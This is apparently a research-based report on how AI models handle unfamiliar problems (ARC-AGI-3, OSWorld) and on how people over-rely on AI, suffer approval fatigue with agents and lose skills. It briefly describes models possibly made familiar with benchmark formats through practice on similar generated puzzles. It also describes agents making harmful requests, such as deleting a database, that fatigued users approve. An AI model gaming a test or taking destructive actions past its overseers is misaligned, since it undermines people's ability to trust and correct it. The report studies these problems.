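Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, expects the new models to do worst on unfamiliar problems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and welcomes its use of explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had advocated for years. He considers how robust that ability is to be the key unknown, and predicts many problems with open-ended tasks and the best results where answers can be verified.

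Few measurements exist to test this prediction because a benchmark needs a way to mark answers, and the tasks that are hardest to check are also the hardest to turn into benchmarks. The closest figures come from OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary work in desktop software. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is small compared with the one on ARC-AGI-3, though GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve on OSWorld. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported user complaints about failures in the same week that the model reached 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such complaints follow most releases and don't show how often a model fails.

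### Has general adaptation arrived?

The evidence could mean that the best models can now adapt to new problems in general, or that developers can make any fixed kind of test familiar to models, even when its individual questions are new.

The second reading has a precedent in the two earlier ARC tests, which used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Each puzzle was unique and the official ones were secret, but the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could still prepare a model for them. The model would invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The secret puzzles would then resemble ones it had practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by design or by accident. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of bare numbers, referred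 in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned them.

High scores on those puzzles may also have overstated what the models had learned. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models to apply each puzzle's rule and also to write it as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create an example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21–58% of them. On 50 new hand-made puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%.

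That last result is less bad than it sounds, because someone who passes each of five independent tests 60% of the time will pass all five only 8% of the time, and at 40% each, only 1%. Beger and colleagues did not measure how people would do on the five tests, and they mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the results may not apply to their successors. Models also often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly, which is more telling because a person who understood the rule would seldom do that.

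Results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain by familiarity with the games. The foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, and a model wouldn't learn the rules of the next game by practicing on similar ones. Practice could still teach it how to explore, when to doubt a theory and how to take notes. People who have played many puzzle games have the same advantage, and they are still considered able to handle a new one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this practice a commercial model has had.

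*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives some support to each reading. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public contest leaderboard with an openly available model, on a single graphics processor with no internet access. It tried short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files it could consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so it must have learned their rules while playing. But he designed the procedure for this contest and attributes the score to many separate design and training choices, so he did some of the adapting himself.

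The two readings lead to different predictions about a change of format. If adaptation were fully general, a model that excels at unfamiliar games should also do well in unfamiliar kitchens. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games but succeeded in only 23.2% of its attempts in the kitchens. Much of the gap may come from perception and memory rather than from reasoning about new rules. For someone relying on the system, the cause matters less than the fact that a top score in one unfamiliar condition did not predict success in the other. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones, according to Faisal.

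ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It cautions that its games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Because the rules are deterministic, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a model can rely on a single clear observation. The game also doesn't change while the model thinks, some games have an undo key, and losing a level only uses up actions. A weather service facing record heat has none of these advantages, since the weather keeps changing while forecasters work and a late warning can't be undone. The 2026 results are good evidence about AI in new situations where it can experiment safely and see at once whether it succeeded, but much weaker evidence about situations where it must succeed on the first attempt.

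## How a reliable system reduces the attention people pay to it

Checking an AI system's work takes time, and when the system is reliable, most checks find no errors. People therefore tend to check less the longer a system performs well. This is often sensible, but it makes them more likely to miss errors if the system starts to make more of them.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

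error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes $10 worth of someone's time. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $40 on average. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check saves only $4, which is $6 less than it costs. Checks save more than they cost only when the error rate is above 1.25%.

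Someone who stops checking when the error rate is 0.5% has made a reasonable decision. If conditions change and the error rate rises to 30%, a check becomes worth $240, and each unchecked case costs $230 more on average than a checked one. About 26 such cases cancel what the person saved by not checking the previous 1,000. The person may also not notice the change, because they would have found out by checking.

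Even someone who knows that conditions sometimes change may be right not to check. Suppose 1% of cases are unfamiliar and have the 30% error rate, while the rest have the 0.5% rate, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. The overall error rate is about 0.8%, which is still below break-even, so never checking remains the best policy. But the unfamiliar 1% of cases account for 38% of the losses. Checking everything becomes worthwhile only when unfamiliar cases exceed about 2.5% of the total.

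This reasoning treats one loss of $100,000 the same as a hundred losses of $1,000. That is reasonable for a bank approving small loans, but not if a single large loss would close the bank. The reasoning also assumes that people weigh costs and benefits sensibly, which experiments only partly support.

### Complacency and automation bias in simulated flight

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After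 about 20 minutes, participants with a constant rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed than those with a changing rate.

When participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This fits the checking model, since much of the drawback of checking is that it takes attention from other work. The model less easily explains why constant reliability made a difference, since some of the constant routines had low reliability. People may relax when a system behaves predictably, even if it isn't especially reliable.

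The best-known experiment on automation bias was published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same work, describes a flying task in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed buttons at certain points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told this group that the gauges were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

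| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score while causing errors that the other group almost never made. Only one participant resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. On these averages, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had been silent or wrong in more than about 20% of events, instead of 12%. (The 20% is rough, because any response to a silent event counted as noticing it.)

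Excessive trust doesn't explain the result. Participants thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, and they reported trying as hard as the group without it. If they believed this during the task, they had good reason to check the gauges. According to Aviation Today (2000), Skitka and her colleagues also considered the explanations that people put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they tend to defer to a computer as an authority.

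Professional pilots made the same kind of error. In simulated flights, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

### Less effort with better AI

If people make less effort when checking is seldom useful, they should work less hard with a better system. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and these judgments could be scored because the applicants had taken an international skills test. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to receive no advice or advice from an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and practised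 on eight applications with feedback.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent less time on each application than recruiters with the 75% accurate AI. They also put in less effort, which Dell'Acqua measured partly by how many sections of a CV they opened. They were more likely to follow the AI's advice automatically, and they judged applications less accurately. These effects came mostly from the more experienced recruiters.

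Dell'Acqua also gives a formal model of why better AI might lead to worse decisions. The AI sends a signal, from which the recruiter works out the probability that a candidate is good. The recruiter can then go with the more likely answer, or investigate at a cost C and be certain of the right one. A right decision is worth 1. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C, because otherwise the risk of error is smaller than the cost. If half of all candidates are good and C is 0.1, his formulas give these results:

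| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases the recruiter leaves to the AI | Final decisions that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Moving from the 75% AI to the 87.5% AI raises the number of wrong decisions by more than half. The recruiter is still better off, because the combined loss from errors and effort falls from 0.090 to 0.056 per case. An employer who is harmed by the errors and doesn't notice the saved effort sees only more wrong decisions.

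The model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but the real recruiters were often wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The last two figures differ by only one percentage point. The difference was clearer on a score that also included the recruiters' stated confidence, but it was barely statistically significant.

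Collins draws the opposite lesson from the experiment, that recruiters with the better AI overrode it too often, since they would have scored 85% by accepting all its advice. He also points out that one group read that its AI had performed "very well" and the other read "well", so it isn't clear what they were reacting to. He is more optimistic that the findings on time and effort would hold up in a repeat. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people try less hard with better AI, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

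### Looking carefully and still being misled

The checking model uses a fixed chance of catching an error. In practice, that chance can fall because people lose the skill to recognise errors or because the AI's advice changes how they see the case. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.2 in the earlier example, a check at a 5% error rate is worth $10 instead of $40, which only covers its cost.

AI advice seems to have had this effect on nurses. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had emergencies and low concern for the others. Depending on the version they saw, participants had no AI help, a predicted chance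 of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both.

Participants performed 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. Adding the notes, which might have helped people spot a bad prediction, made no significant difference. If every prediction were as helpful or as misleading as these, the AI would worsen nurses' average performance once more than about 36% of predictions were misleading.

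The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. The nurses could in principle have corrected its mistakes, but they misjudged those same cases when shown a misleading prediction. Participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, though Morey and colleagues conclude from further analysis that they were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Telling people to pay more attention would probably achieve little in such cases.

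Advice can also do no measurable damage yet leave people no more accurate than the model alone on the questions where help is most needed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, from a set covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. They showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

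Most of that gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

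Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on average people were no less accurate with the wrong suggestions than they were alone. A more cautious conclusion is that people rarely managed to correct the model. The experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a modest improvement. The participants were members of the public, and many questions would have been hard for anyone without specialist training.

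Wrong advice did make people worse in a larger study at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3%. It makes sense for people to judge those sentences, so the researchers tested which kinds of AI help were useful to people judging them.

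On sentences the AI had judged correctly, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning got 84–86% right, compared with 71% for people working alone. On sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than people working alone. The same thing happened when people saw only a verdict and a confidence score. Search results and quotations with no verdict raised accuracy to 79% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong.

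These effects changed as people gained experience. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were unaided. A company that tested the fact-checker only on beginners would have misjudged its effect on experienced staff.

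### Approval fatigue

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and often ask the user for permission before taking one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who face a stream of these requests develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users supervise an agent while trying to get their own work done. To judge one of its requests properly, they would have to remember its plan and earlier actions, and foresee what its next action might cause. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it, so experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and the evidence they cite about agents is early. Some of it is programmers' complaints that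 the work is stultifying.

The checking model suggests that approving requests without reading them can be reasonable. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session and each has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. With the same figures as before, reviewing all 100 would cost $1,000 and save about $400, even though there is a 39% chance that at least one is harmful.

The stakes vary from one request to the next. Reading a file may be harmless, while deleting a database could cost $100,000, which makes checking that request worth $400. If both requests show the same approval button, someone who has just approved 99 harmless actions may well approve the deletion too. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers can use people's responses to train later models, so careless approvals could reinforce an agent's bad actions.

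### When people rely too little

People also ignore AI systems that are right. In the DeepMind study, no form of help brought people close to 100% on the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed good advice more often than bad advice misled them, but the detailed results show how much this depended on the situation:

| | Kept a wrong answer when an AI had the right one | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
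| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Team was confident in its first answer | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Team was unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| An AI agreed with the team's first answer | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI agreed with it | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Confident teams were far more likely to miss good advice than to be misled by bad advice. Unsure teams were misled at a higher rate than they missed good advice, but they seldom started with the right answer, so they were misled in only three cases and missed good advice in about nine. Under-reliance was worst when one of a team's two AI helpers gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one.

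The overall rate of over-reliance was low in large part because at least one AI agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 cases where the team started with the right answer, so the team had little reason to change. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up right answers at a far higher rate than they kept wrong ones. This is the reverse of the overall pattern, although it is based on only eight abandoned answers.

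The tournament also shows that attention doesn't always fade with use. When a team's two AIs disagreed and one was right, the team picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time later. The players were experienced, cared about winning, committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' advice, and could watch the AIs fail.

Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common also depends on how often the AI is wrong, because a less accurate AI gives people more wrong advice to accept and less right advice to reject. At the rates in the used-car experiment (about 56% of wrong advice accepted and 32% of right advice rejected), over-reliance becomes more common than under-reliance once the AI is wrong in more than about 36% of cases. If the AI were wrong 0.5% of the time, nearly all the mistakes would be under-reliance. A change in conditions that makes the AI less accurate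 could therefore make over-reliance the more common mistake, even if people treat the advice exactly as before. The less common mistake can still be the more harmful one, as when a nurse overlooks an emergency.

### Reliance when conditions change

None of the experiments described here directly tested reliance under distribution shift. In such a test, people would use a system on familiar cases until their habits settled. The researchers would then change the cases without warning and measure whether people checked more. Skitka's team spread the aid's errors evenly over the whole session, and the nurses saw only ten cases. Parasuraman and colleagues varied their system's reliability, but they did so every ten minutes, which gave participants a reason to stay alert.

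*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on management consultants. One task, chosen because the AI could not solve it, combined a tricky statistical problem with misleading data. According to Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it. So using AI caused between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the people who would otherwise have succeeded to fail. This shows how much reliance reduces accuracy on a task beyond an AI's abilities, but not how long people take to notice that their usual tasks have changed.

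Other experiments suggest that people adjust too little to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. If they expected the success rate they had just seen and cared only about the average payoff, they should have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, respectively.

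Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Raising the error rate by 40 percentage points lowered bids by 6 cents, when it should have lowered them by 20. Participants bid too little for the tool when it was good, but about the right amount when it was poor. If the trend continued, they would start to overpay at an error rate of roughly 60%. Some caution was reasonable, since participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones, so people did not treat a surprising error as a stronger warning.

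The quiz teams faced a similar decision in the part of the game where AI teammates could answer without asking, since a team could silence an AI that was losing it points. Compared with the best timing in hindsight, 73% of these decisions came too late and 18% too early, although the early ones missed by more, almost ten questions on average. That standard assumes knowledge of future questions, so no team could have met it. Still, the players usually kept a failing AI too long even though they saw its mistakes within seconds, and people in most jobs find out about an AI's errors much later.

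## How skills weaken when AI does the work

People need skill as well as attention to spot an AI's errors and to do the task when the AI is unavailable. Those who have worked with AI may do worse without it for several reasons. Their skill may have decayed from lack of practice. They may never have learned it, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. Or they may still have it but make less effort without the tool.

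A single test without AI can't tell these processes apart, since each of them lowers the score. Further evidence can:

| Process | Useful comparison | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decay | The same person's earlier performance | Scores fall further as time without practice grows, stay low even when good results earn money, and recover with practice |
| Non-learning | Similar people who learned without AI | The person has no earlier level to return to, and improves only with teaching or fresh practice |
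| Reduced effort | The same person with a reason to try | The person hurries or gives up early, and scores return to normal as soon as the result matters |

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer.

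Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, as part of a trial that switched the system on for some days and off for others at random. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

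| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The random switching makes the last two rows comparable with each other, but not with the first. Other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen without any doctor getting worse. The adjustment can't rule this out, because the reason for the examination was unknown for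 37% of patients.

The detection rate with the AI on is a further reason for doubt. It was no higher than before the AI arrived, and possibly lower, even though the same system had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier randomised trial. Either the doctors became less careful on AI days too, or the patients were different. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the AI helped, although both rates are below the rate before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of such systems may have overstated their benefit in this way, by comparing doctors using AI with unassisted doctors whom the AI had already made less careful.

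The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but doctors found so few that the study could easily have missed a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists the season as another possible cause.

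If the AI did cause the fall, skill decay is the least likely explanation. The doctors had decades of practice and still did almost half of their examinations without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working unaided. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, but they had no record of how long each doctor in their own study spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been a direct sign of effort. In a published reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers compare the effect to the weakening of pilots' manual skills and describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

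### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

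| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but that remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Three of those with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the final phase, which raised the group's overall rate. For the experienced doctors, the data don't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

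The Polish doctors had the AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely by the final phase. If skills had decayed, some loss should have remained after the AI was removed. Reduced effort could have ended at that point, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary in this way. Their results for the final phase are averaged over many examinations, though, so they could hide a short dip just after the AI was removed.

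A Japanese study is a closer match to the Polish one, because its doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 2,356 examinations without AI, detection did not decline over three years. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but cautions that the study covers one hospital and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask a loss of skill.

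*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than those using it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones, and argues that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the patients examined without AI may have been more ill, since the researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning them to rooms at random. That would also make the steady detection rate without AI less reassuring.

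The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, still found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the three studies do not rule out a temporary drop in care while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, but they provide little evidence that experienced doctors lose the skill itself within months.

### Students and programmers who did not learn

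The evidence is better for non-learning, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, in an experiment that Tsipursky (2026) describes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Some students practised with a chatbot that could give them answers. Others had a guided tutor designed to make them work on the problem. A third group had ordinary classroom practice and is the baseline for the figures below.

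| | Practice with AI | Later exam without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutor more than doubled practice scores but produced no detectable gain in the exam. It was ahead of the other tool on both measures, so a school that compared the two by practice scores would have chosen the better one. But the school would have been wrong to conclude that either tool had taught students more mathematics.

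Adults with relevant experience can fail to learn too. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 software engineers. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and all could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution.

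In a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the engineers without AI had more practice at it. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while the AI users ran into one. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

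Screen recordings showed that the engineers used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
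| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. But the engineers chose their own way of working, and the more skilled ones may have asked better questions. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) says this part of the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

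The trial covered about an hour of learning and a quiz minutes later, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Its participants earned a flat fee and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for a job. The assistant used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered questions in a chat window. The trial did not test agents that write whole programs by themselves, which many programmers now use. Anthropic expects these agents to cause a larger loss of learning.

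### Giving up sooner

Reduced effort is hard to see in a test score. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, made it more visible by letting people skip problems. In their main experiment on fractions, 585 people first took a short test without help. Some then worked through 11 problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the rest worked unaided. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping a problem meant choosing not to try.

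The people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and skipped 10%, while the others solved 77% and skipped 7%. Of the problems they attempted, the two groups got about 79% and 83% right, so giving up accounts for only part of the gap. The difference in skipping was also small enough to be due to chance. An earlier version of the experiment found larger effects on both measures (57% against 74% solved, and 20% against 11% skipped), but it was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by asking the AI.

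People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI users either missed useful practice or tried less hard. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because participants earned no extra money for right answers.

When asked afterwards how they had used the AI, 61% of users said mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. This difference could come mostly from the kind of people who chose to ask for hints, rather than from how they used the AI, even though scores on the first test did not differ significantly. The 37 people who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Those two groups had practically the same experience, so the difference between them must come mostly from the kind of people who chose to ignore the AI.

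### Essays and accounting

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-publicised study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the session most relevant to skill loss, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had used no tools wrote with it.

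Liu and colleagues list this study among those limited by small samples. Its measures of skill are also indirect. Lower brain activity may mean only that the writers had less to do, which is the purpose of the tool. Someone who cannot quote an essay has not absorbed its text, but they might still be able to write a good one unaided.

The clearest case of skill decay involves accounting software that did not use AI. In a 2018 study, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila found that accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time it was taken away (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). One group of accountants can't show how common such losses are, but ten years without practice is a far more plausible cause of decay than three months of partial use. Current AI tools have not existed long enough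 for a comparable study.

### Workers who keep what they learn

Some people continue to perform better after losing access to an AI they have worked with. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which examined an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept part of their improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the strongest ones. The outages were not a planned experiment and the study covers one company, so the evidence that agents learned from the assistant is only suggestive.

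A third possibility is that people lose the gain when they stop using AI but are no less skilled than before. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost their extra ability once they no longer had the AI.

These cases probably differ in whether the AI replaces practice or adds information to it. A support agent with a suggested reply still has to decide whether to send it, see how the customer reacts and handle the next question. Without the AI, the agent would have had the same conversations with less guidance. A student who copies a solution skips the practice that the problem was set to provide. On this account, the guided tutor did no harm because students still had to do the mathematics.

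Tsipursky offers a similar explanation as a hypothesis, since no study has compared these mechanisms directly. The settings also differ in other ways. The support agents already had a job to do and got constant feedback, and a conversation has many acceptable replies, while a fraction problem has one right answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes the missing experiment, which would vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and link records of AI use to results on tests taken without AI. Fan argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations. Experiments also need a comparison group that doesn't use AI, which is getting difficult to maintain. In early trials for the engineers' study, about a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

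### From ordinary tasks to unfamiliar conditions

Losing skills is most worrying when conditions change. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft argued in a 2025 paper that automating routine work deprives people of practice, "leaving them atrophied and unprepared when the exceptions do arise" (quoted in Al-Sibai, 2025, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI*). They surveyed 319 people about how they used AI at work. Those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking, but the survey did not test how anyone handled an exception.

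The experiments did not test people in unfamiliar conditions either. The Polish doctors saw ordinary patients, the students sat an exam on what they had practised, and the final fraction problems were much like the earlier ones. The engineers' questions about faulty code came closest, because finding an unexpected fault is part of dealing with new conditions. But the faults involved concepts from the tasks the engineers had just done.

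The loss on unfamiliar problems could be larger than these studies suggest, because people who have only seen a method's results don't understand why it works and so can't adapt it. The loss could also be smaller if AI handles the routine cases and passes the unusual ones to people, who then get more practice at the cases where they are needed. But the AI has to recognise the unusual cases, and the research on calibration shows that it often doesn't.

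A direct test would have people work with or without AI for several months, then give both groups familiar and unfamiliar problems to solve without it. If the AI users scored 6 points lower on familiar problems and 20 points lower on unfamiliar ones, that would support the idea that dependence does more harm when conditions change. A gap of 6 points on both would mean that dependence weakens skills equally for both kinds of problem. The loss would still matter more in unfamiliar conditions, because the AI is wrong more often there and people have to rely on themselves.

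### When losing a skill does no harm

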